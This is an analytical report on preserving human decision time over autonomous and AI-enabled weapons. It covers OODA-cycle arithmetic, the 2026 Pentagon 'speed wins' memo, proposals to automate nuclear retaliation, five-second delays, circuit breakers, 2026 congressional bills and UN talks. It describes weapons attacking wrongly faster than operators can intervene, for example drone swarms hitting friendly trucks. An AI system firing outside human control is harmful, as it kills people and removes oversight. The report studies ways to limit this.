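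### How much a human step costs

In a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, the writer argues that having a person make the decision limits the speed of the whole observe-orient-decide-act cycle. Software can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but an opponent that also automates the decision would be far faster. The writer wants people to keep making most military decisions and limits the argument to contests where speed is decisive.

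An example with invented figures shows the strength and limits of this argument. Suppose a force needs 80 seconds to observe and orient, 15 for a person to decide and 5 to act. The person's decision takes up 15 per cent of the 100-second cycle. If software cuts the 80 seconds to 1, the cycle falls to 21 seconds, and the decision takes up 71 per cent of it. Removing the person would cut the cycle to 6 seconds. The pressure to automate the decision therefore grows as software speeds up the other steps.

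If acting means firing a missile that flies for 180 seconds, the cycle takes 196 seconds with a person in it and 181 without, so removing the person saves less than 8 per cent. A commander should therefore ask how long the rest of the cycle takes before blaming the person for its slowness.

The piece in The Cipher Brief begins with cyber defence, where no weapon has to travel to its target. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The tracker's projection is one minute by 2028. If attacks started that quickly, a defender who waited for a person to approve each repair would often be too late.

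Automatic repairs can also do damage at machine speed. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million computers. Installing it on a small group of computers first would have taken some time but would probably have limited the damage.

The writer also asks what the human reviewer is for, since the software saves little time if she repeats its work, and she may achieve nothing if she doesn't. But checking is often much quicker than searching. Software might search thousands of satellite images to propose one building as a target, and an analyst could then check in a few minutes whether it was a school. The writer accepts that reviewers sometimes catch errors, including obvious ones that AI is bad at recognising, and wants to keep people in those jobs.

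According to the same piece, America's adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States. Claims like this deserve scrutiny because, in the 2.5 version of the table, a side that merely believes its rival has dropped the delay has reason enough to drop its own.

### "Speed wins"

American policy now treats military AI as a race. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk for the department than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth did not define the word or estimate either risk.

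Most of the memo is about how fast the armed forces adopt AI. Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and created a board with the power to waive any requirement not set by law. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said "speed defines victory in the AI era".

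The memo contains no instruction to remove people, and the delay they add, from decisions to fire. But fast adoption can still affect accidents. In the earlier example, an army needed about 1,500 faultless test missions to show that its drones failed less than once in 500 missions. If it changed the model every 30 days and tested each new one before use, it would have to fly 50 test missions a day.

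Militaries have a reasonable case for deploying AI quickly. Soldiers who use a system and report its faults within days may help engineers fix those faults before they kill anyone, and an outdated model may make more mistakes than its replacement. In his memo, Hegseth asks for this kind of rapid feedback. But he also orders monthly reports that focus on how quickly the memo's main projects deploy AI and complete their operational cycles, without requiring a matching count of errors that people caught. Officials who have to show a shorter cycle every month have a reason to shorten human review.

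Chinese and Russian leaders have also linked AI to military power, but their best-known public statements do not weigh speed against reliability so openly. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Neither statement shows how much time for human judgment Russia or China would give up for speed, and their internal guidance may be blunter.

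China has publicly taken a more cautious position on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that people, not AI, should control them. Horowitz lists China, France, Britain and the United States as countries that have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Russia is not on his list, and in 2018 Putin described plans for an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear weapon.

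Russia's autonomous Molniya drones are stronger evidence of its willingness to give up human control, at least in conventional weapons, than any speech. But Russia seems to have automated them mainly because Ukraine could jam their radio links, a problem that faster human reactions would not have solved.

Public statements can also affect what a rival does. A Chinese planner who reads that the Pentagon cares more about speed than about imperfect alignment may become less confident of American restraint. If that confidence falls below two-thirds in the 2.5 version of the table, China's best choice is to drop its own delay.

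### Automating nuclear retaliation

Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, shared the worry of critics of fast weapons that people will have too little time. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), they concluded that the United States might need to automate its nuclear response. They warned that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. That could be too little time to detect the attack, reach the president and send out orders.

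Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. An AI system would detect an attack, choose the matching response and direct the nuclear forces. They admitted that the system would be hard to train, because a program can learn Go by playing it repeatedly but cannot practise nuclear war.

Lowther and McGiffin listed three other options. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, attack first when it saw an enemy preparing to, or put missiles so close to its rivals that they would be short of time too. Attacking first or moving missiles closer would leave someone with even less time to think. Forces that could survive a first strike would let a president wait. Lowther and McGiffin objected that this meant accepting many American deaths in that strike, but launching sooner would not save those people from warheads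 already in flight.

*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. That is slightly unfair, because the president would choose the possible responses. But software would still determine whether an attack was under way, the step at which officers at NORAD and in the Soviet Union had caught false alarms.

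In an article replying to Lowther and McGiffin, O'Brien denied that warning times had changed much. Over a long distance, Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile and so gives leaders more time. Russia's Poseidon torpedo cannot reach a command base in Nebraska. Submarines had been able to threaten Washington with cruise missiles since the Cold War. He accepted that Washington was still vulnerable, but some American missile submarines are always at sea and could retaliate even if the city were destroyed.

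He also doubted that software could handle the information available in a war. A Go program always has the exact position of every piece, but in a nuclear crisis an enemy would try to feed the system false data before the fighting and might destroy its sensors once the fighting began. He preferred cheaper ways to protect the ability to respond, such as mobile command posts, sealed orders aboard submarines, and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in the air to stay up longer.

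The two men restated their case more firmly in 2024 in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. They described a manual mode, in which the system would remind the president of the response he had chosen in peacetime, and an automatic mode, in which it would carry out that response. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree about each piece of data, and a person would step in if they did not. The system would also need more than one kind of sensor, as American missile warning does now.

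These safeguards would help against some false alarms. A rule requiring radar to confirm satellite warnings would have stopped the Soviet false alarm of 1983. In 1979, however, exercise data entered the live computers at NORAD, and several algorithms reading the same false data might all have reported an attack. No person would then have been involved, because the design calls for one only when the algorithms disagree.

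Manual mode is easier to defend. According to the article in War on the Rocks, the president has less than ten minutes to decide, and presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises. Practising and thinking through the options in peacetime would help a president decide faster, without letting software launch anything.

The proposal takes its name from a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which shows that some automation can give people more time. Accounts of it differ. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a system that, once switched on, used sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it then found no working link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. Soviet leaders who trusted the system had less reason to launch at the first warning, because retaliation could follow even if they were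 dead. The American system would not have this advantage, because its automatic mode would respond to incoming weapons before any had exploded.

Besides coping with short warning, a government might automate its nuclear weapons to make its threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a machine can claim to have no way of backing down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, with different Russian threats against countries that might help Estonia.

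People found explicit nuclear threats more credible than vague ones. Automated threats had some further advantage over threats that people would carry out, but Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence somewhat inconsistent. Answers about an imaginary crisis also may not predict what leaders would do in a real one. Members of the public thought automation made an accidental nuclear attack more likely, but the MPs did not think so to any significant degree.

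## Delays, limits and rules that could preserve human time

A government that wants people to keep some control over fast weapons can make the weapons wait before they fire, require a person to approve each attack, restrict where and how long they search, or have them stop automatically when they pass a set limit. It can also agree with a rival to keep their forces further apart and to talk when a machine does something unintended.

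Four criteria help in judging these measures: how much usable time people gain, what disadvantage the measure creates in combat, whether it still works when the weapon is out of contact with its operators, and whether an opponent can check that it is in place. Checking matters because a government that doubts its rival's restraint has reason to drop its own delay.

| Measure | Usable time | Cost in combat | Out of contact | Can an opponent check it? |
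|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second wait | 5 s at most, less if several targets appear together | Small against trucks, large against missiles | Nobody can use the wait | No |
| Approval of each attack | As long as the operator takes | High when many weapons arrive at once | Attacks stop | No |
| Limits on duration, area and number of attacks | None, but a fault does less damage | Misses targets that appear late or elsewhere | Works | Only if the limit is physical |
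| Automatic halt | As long as the halt lasts | May interrupt a justified attack | Works if the weapon keeps its own count | No |
| Distance between forces | Extra distance ÷ closing speed | Worse surveillance and position | Works | Yes, by radar |
| Hotline between governments | Minutes or hours, if someone answers | Almost none | Cannot recall a weapon | Yes, by calling |

### The five-second proposal

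In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, proposed that Congress require a minimum decision window of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Operational commanders could waive the delay when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Time-critical defensive systems would be exempt.

In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik gives two examples of exempt systems: active protection on armoured vehicles, and guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells. She treats five seconds as a minimum. Commanders could require longer where there are many civilians, the type of target is ambiguous, or a mistake would be hard to reverse.

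She places the five seconds between two limits. She argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, and that they gain little after seven. Those figures come mainly from driving studies, and seven seconds is too short for judging speeds.

The upper limit of about ten seconds comes from research on telling friend from foe, where operators did significantly worse when the positions on their displays arrived about ten seconds late. Viteznik infers that waiting longer than that can do real harm. But those operators were working from late data, whereas an operator who studies a live display for 20 seconds keeps getting newer information, so this research is no reason to hurry her.

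ARI's main military example also suggests that the window should be longer than five seconds. If, as ARI claims, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had up to ten seconds and could do nothing with them, five would not be enough either. Viteznik concedes that a five-second minimum "doesn't fix that problem", but thinks it could make a fix possible. The British inquiry found that the crew had much longer than ten seconds, which further weakens the case for a five-second minimum.

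The delay also might not have applied to the Tornado, because defences against incoming missiles would be exempt and the crew's screen showed an incoming missile. If Congress defined the exemption by the kind of target, the wrong label that caused the accident would also have switched off the delay. If Congress exempted whole systems instead, Patriot might never have had a delay, even against aircraft.

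Viteznik opens with an imagined case in which five more seconds would help little without better information. A naval intelligence officer sees a recommendation to attack a fast boat, with a confidence score of 94 per cent. She has no time to ask whether the radio signal the software matched to the boat really came from it. Five more seconds would let her think of the question, but she could answer it only if her display already showed the evidence.

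The wording leaves two more things open. A weapon that counted to five and then fired unless somebody objected would satisfy a rule that five seconds must pass. ARI says that the window would make human approval the normal arrangement, but a law would have to require approval separately. It would also have to deal with targets that appear together:

time per target = length of the window ÷ number of recommendations in it

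If 20 recommendations arrive at once, each with a five-second countdown, the operator has a quarter of a second for each. Running the countdowns one after another would give her five seconds for each and take 100 seconds in total.

A five-second countdown before every attack could still be useful, even if nobody can think much in that time, because it slows the weapon's rate of fire. In the earlier example, forty drones attacked friendly trucks once every 4 seconds, and operators needed 20 seconds to stop them. If each attack takes five seconds longer, every drone makes two wrong attacks instead of five, and the total falls from 200 to 80. For the drones that attacked every 0.4 seconds, it falls from 800 to 120. This works only if a drone cannot start the next countdown before the current one ends. If it can, the faster drones still use up their ammunition within 20 seconds and make all 800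 wrong attacks.

The effect of a five-second delay depends on the target. In that time, a truck at 60 kilometres per hour moves a little over 80 metres, which a drone can easily follow. A missile at 900 metres per second covers 4.5 kilometres. The captain who had to decide within 7 seconds to leave time for a second shot would have only 2 seconds. Viteznik accepts that a five-second minimum delay would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that attacked at machine speed, but points out that American systems already operate with delays from slow data links.

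When communications are cut off, the delay gives nobody time to decide, because the operator cannot see the recommendation. ARI itself calls jammed communications the strongest case for autonomy, and that is also when commanders would have the most reason to ask for waivers. Congress would at least learn from a count of those waivers how often the armed forces thought they could not wait five seconds. ARI's better argument for the rule is that somebody would have to justify removing a person's time to decide, which nobody has to do now.

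### Approving each attack

An approval rule changes what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose she is too busy to look at one recommendation in five. A weapon that fires when its countdown ends would carry out those attacks unchecked, while one that waits for approval would carry out none of them. But one justified attack in five would also have to wait. That delay is acceptable when the target is a fuel depot, but it could be fatal for a ship under missile attack.

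Human approval need not take long. ARI quotes Scharre's point that people would only have to authorise the target, not steer the weapon, since homing missiles already guide themselves. The delay is then the time the operator takes to decide plus the lag in the radio link. Small drones can cope with an unreliable link if the operator chooses the target before the connection drops.

An approval given in advance can become outdated, however, because people may walk into the blast area before the drone arrives. A military could make approvals expire after two minutes, so that a drone that had not yet reached its target would need a new approval or have to break off the attack. This would leave less time for circumstances to change after the operator's decision, but an enemy could save a target by jamming the drone until the approval expired.

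### Limits on duration, area and number of attacks

A commander can set limits on a weapon before launch, and these limits keep working when nobody can contact the weapon. They reduce the harm that an intervention would have to prevent, but they do not give anyone more time to intervene.

The following figures are invented. A drone flying at 80 kilometres per hour scans a strip 500 metres wide, so it searches 40 square kilometres in an hour. On average, there is one civilian vehicle that resembles the target in every two square kilometres, and the software mistakes one in a hundred of these vehicles for a real target.

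expected wrong attacks = area searched × lookalikes per km² × chance of mistaking each one

In an hour the drone passes 20 lookalikes and makes an average of 0.2 wrong attacks, or one in every five flights. A 15-minute limit cuts that to one in 20. Restricting the search to 4 square kilometres around a known enemy position cuts it to one in 50, or lower if there are fewer civilians there. A drone with a single warhead can make at most one wrong attack, even if the estimate is far too low.

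Limiting the area where a weapon can operate also keeps it in surroundings like those its developers trained it for. ARI reports that Maven's image-recognition software was trained mainly on data from Afghanistan and was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until the developers added satellite images of Ukraine. ARI would require every contractor to list the environments where its system is unreliable. A commander could use that list to set the boundary of the area.

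A time limit would mostly hamper weapons that hunt for hidden targets. Harpy circles for so long because an enemy may keep a radar switched off most of the time. With a limit of 15 minutes, the radar crew could avoid attack by keeping the radar off until the time ran out.

### Automatic halts

A circuit breaker halts a weapon when it reaches a set limit. The simplest kind counts attacks. If each of the forty drones had to stop after two attacks until an operator renewed its permission, a shared fault would cause 80 wrong attacks, however fast the drones were and however slowly the operators reacted. Each drone keeps its own count, so jamming cannot defeat the halt. A limit for the whole group could be lower, say 20 attacks, but the drones would have to communicate to share a count.

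A breaker that counts attacks cannot distinguish a disaster from a successful ambush. If 40 drones find a real enemy column, they will attack many vehicles in a few seconds, and the breaker will then stop them with most of the column intact. An enemy who learned the limit could also trigger the breaker with cheap decoys. If 40 drones attacked a base, a breaker that stopped the base's guns after 12 shots would be worse than no breaker.

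A better circuit breaker would look for signs of a mistake. It should stop an attack if the software identifies dozens of "enemy" trucks behind its own side's front line, even with high confidence in each identification. Such a breaker would catch only the mistakes its designers had thought of, but it would not depend on human reaction time.

Another design stops a drone unless it keeps receiving a signal, perhaps once a minute. If the signal fails, a drone flying at 80 kilometres per hour can travel at most 1.3 kilometres before its permission to continue runs out. A military facing heavy jamming is likely to switch this protection off.

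### Who could halt both sides

In the flash crash, an exchange could halt trading, but no equivalent body can halt two navies in a strait. In theory, the navies could give a neutral body a code that switched off both sides' weapons, but neither would trust this arrangement in a war, since anyone who stole the code could disarm a fleet.

Each side can still install a circuit breaker that halts its own automatic retaliation. In the earlier model, force grew by 10 per cent in each one-second round and reached 304 times its starting level after a minute. If Blue's software stopped returning fire after ten rounds and referred the decision to an officer, force would have grown only 2.6-fold by then. The exchange would end there if Red's weapons fire only in response to attacks, but not if their orders are to keep firing until Blue's ships sink.

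Blue can give up less through this restraint by halting only its attacks on Red's ships and aircraft while its missile defences keep working. Software would do this more reliably than a crew under fire. However, Red might mistake the pause for a shortage of ammunition and keep attacking. If both sides had discussed such a rule in peacetime, Red could more easily recognise the pause as restraint.

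### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The latest published version of Directive 3000.09, from January 2023, sets no minimum time for a human decision and does not require a person to approve every attack. A weapon's design must leave the people who command and operate it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Viteznik complains that a weapon could comply even if its operator only glanced at a recommendation, or if nobody approved it.

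The directive requires testing to show that a weapon will complete its attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If the weapon cannot do so, it must stop or get further input from an operator before continuing. The period limits how long the weapon may go on attacking, and could be ten minutes or a whole day. The rule does not guarantee operators any set amount of time to react after they notice an error.

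Operators must also have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks do not need this approval if a person supervises them and they fire only at objects.

### The bills in Congress

Several American bills introduced in 2026 would put human control into law, but they treat time quite differently.

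| Proposal | What it requires that affects human time | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | A person authorises each lethal strike | Introduced in March |
| HALO Act | Attacks stay within a set period, area and group of targets, or stop for human review | Introduced on 8 June, sent to committee |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Oversight or approval, plus a second source for each target | Introduced on 17 July |
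| Senate version of the 2027 defence bill | Means for people to supervise, intervene and stop | Under negotiation with the House |

Neither the HALO Act nor the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act sets a minimum number of seconds, and published summaries of the other two proposals mention none.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act comes closest to requiring a human in the loop. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, it would bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation and bar the Pentagon from using AI to authorise nuclear launches. An operator could still authorise a strike in half a second, so the Act's effect would depend on what the operator had to do first.

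Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act (U.S. Senate, *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, 2026) would turn much of the directive into law. A weapon would need a commander's review before it attacked targets outside its authorisation or searched a wider area. If it could not keep to its limits, it would have to stop the engagement until people had worked out what was wrong. The bill would also require real-time or near-real-time feedback on the quality of the weapon's data, which could help an operator notice a fault sooner.

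The HALO Act is the only one of these proposals with a published rule for lost communications. If an uncrewed platform lost contact, its weapon could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The Pentagon's 2012 directive applied a similar rule to semi-autonomous weapons, and the bill would extend it to autonomous ones. But the clause mentions "general classes" of targets as well as individual ones, so it could be read as allowing an operator to select a whole class in advance. The people who launched the drone at Zaporizhzhia had apparently selected propane tanks as a class in this way.

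Like the directive, the HALO Act would exempt supervised defences against sudden or very large attacks from its advance review. The Act's exemption would not apply if the engagement zone included densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure, which is sensible because airliners take off near cities. The design rules, including the one on halting, would apply to all these defences, whether or not they were exempt from review.

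Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that two Democrats and a Republican introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in the House. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of autonomous or AI-enabled systems. Because oversight alone would be enough, a person watching forty drones could satisfy the requirement. The bill would exempt missile defences and other systems that intercept incoming weapons, so it would not have covered the Patriots of 2003.

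Its more promising idea is to require commanders or operators, for five years, to verify each target with a secondary source or with data that did not come exclusively from AI. Past accidents suggest that independent evidence helps people at least as much as extra seconds do. Yet the rule might not have saved the school in Minab. If officials were right to blame outdated data, the old record listing the building as part of a naval base might have counted as the second source. A stronger rule would require recent evidence from a source that did not share the first one's errors.

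The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) also calls for a report, within a year, on how far its rules had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. It does not require a count of the wrongful attacks the checks had stopped, so Congress would learn about the drawbacks of preserving human time but not the benefits.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill on 10 June. The text would forbid lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This repeats the directive's vague phrase, but the Arms Control Association describes several requirements that make it more specific. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control through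 fail-safe mechanisms. The committee would also prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee still largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House version of the defence bill has its own AI incident reporting programme, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Either could start to fill the gap in data on how often crews catch a weapon's mistakes. The record would have to include how many seconds each crew had to react. Under the Senate text, the Pentagon's testing office would check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

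The defence bill has the best chance of becoming law. Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's version on 14 July because of the war in Iran and the level of spending. The House passed its own version eight days later on a nearly party-line vote (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Staff began merging the two versions in September, although the full Senate had not passed its version.

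Legal 500 judged in mid-November that the bill would probably still become law, but that neither chamber was likely to vote before December (*The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). Its list of major disputes does not include the autonomous weapons rules, which may mean that the negotiators broadly agree on them, or only that larger disputes are getting more attention. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the defence budget to be settled together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Congress was still negotiating the final text on 28 November (Huber, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*, 2026). Any separate bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

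### The Red Cross and the UN talks

American law would not slow anybody else's weapons. The main international forum on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed the subject for more than a decade.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would ban those that target people or whose effects people cannot predict well enough, and restrict the rest. The ICRC's May 2021 position called for limits on the duration, area and scale of their use, and for supervision that allows people to intervene and switch them off in time.

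The ICRC did not say how many seconds "in time" means, probably rightly, because a figure that suits a drone hunting trucks would be useless for a ship's gun. Its proposed bans would also provide some of the protection that extra time would. Banning unpredictable weapons would help operators spot errors sooner, because they would know what correct behaviour looks like. Under a ban on targeting people, a weapon would not mistake a farmer for a soldier, though it could still kill him by attacking his tractor.

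At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the convention's members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The experts had already agreed on elements that such an instrument might contain, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced organisers to cancel several formal meetings earlier in the week.

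Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it urged them to act on a resolution from a month earlier, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Those states could negotiate elsewhere, without the consensus rule, as other governments did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. A treaty without the United States and Russia would still restrain its members, but it would not reassure a member facing either power.

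### Agreements on incidents

Rivals can also agree on how their forces behave when they meet. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, after years of their ships harassing and sometimes hitting one another. The two navies promised to meet every year to review incidents, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. The agreement did not limit how many ships or weapons either side had, which made it much easier to accept.

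Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Such an agreement could interrupt the chain of events that began when Blue's drone swerved and Red's ship aimed a targeting radar at the drone. The American, Chinese and other navies adopted a voluntary code in 2014 that already advises against aiming such radars at ships and aircraft. If Red's software had followed the same rule for drones, Blue's software would have had no targeting radar to react to.

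The two navies could also agree to keep their machines apart:

time gained = extra distance ÷ closing speed

If a drone flying at 50 metres per second stays at least 2 kilometres from a ship, it needs at least 40 seconds to reach the ship after a sudden turn towards it. An operator who takes 20 seconds to understand the turn then has at least 20 seconds left to respond. If the drone turns from 500 metres away, it can arrive in 10 seconds, before she understands what it is doing. Distance helps less against a missile flying at 300 metres per second, because each extra 20 seconds requires another 6 kilometres.

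A drone kept 2 kilometres away sees less and is in a worse position if fighting starts. But both navies can measure the distance on their own radar, which is a great advantage because neither has to trust the other's software and both can see a breach before anyone shoots.

In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel could help after a first clash, when leaders are deciding whether to order another. An explanation that a drone had swerved by mistake might persuade Red's government not to retaliate. The channel could not interrupt an exchange of fire in which each round lasts one second, because the weapons would fire before an official could pick up the phone.

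A crisis communication channel between governments also depends on someone answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular test calls and named duty officers would make a channel more dependable. The governments would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident, since an officer unsure whether his own drone has malfunctioned may prefer to say nothing.

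### Why a delay in software is hard to verify

Arms control has worked best with things that inspectors can count. Under New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, each country's inspectors visited the other's bases and counted the warheads on selected missiles. But a five-second delay is a line in a program, so a drone with the delay looks the same as one without it. A technician could remove the delay from a thousand drones with one update after the inspectors left.

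An inspector who was shown the code could confirm that it contained a delay, but he would also need proof that every weapon ran the same code and would still run it next month. Few militaries would agree even to show the code, because an enemy who can read the software can look for ways to deceive it.

By watching the weapons in action, opponents can sometimes detect cheating but can hardly ever confirm compliance. If a ship repeatedly fires a tenth of a second after a new target appears, nobody can have examined that target first. If it fires after eight seconds, a person may have approved the shot, or a program may have waited that long before firing. Most of this evidence would also arrive only after the shooting had begun.

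Physical delays are easier to inspect. A state could store its drones without warheads, or keep them in containers that take ten minutes to open, and satellites or visiting inspectors could check that it had done so. But a physical delay slows the response to a real attack as well as to a false alarm, and forces that need ten minutes to get ready are a tempting target for a surprise strike. Physical delays therefore suit weapons kept far from an enemy better than those already within range.

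In 2013 Mark Gubrud, an American physicist, and Jürgen Altmann suggested using records to show that a person had controlled each attack. The military would store the sensor data and the operator's command in a file, then share a digital fingerprint of it. This is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and it would no longer match if anyone edited the file. Investigators could later request the file for a disputed attack and check it against the code, without seeing the rest of the system.

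The fingerprint would show that nobody had altered the record since the attack, but the military could have falsified the record when making it, because a program can forge the press of a button. The file would show how long the operator had looked at the target only if the designers had decided to record that. The method might deter a government from secretly removing human control, but because investigators would examine the record only after an attack, an opponent could not use it during a crisis to check whether the other side's weapons still required a person's approval.
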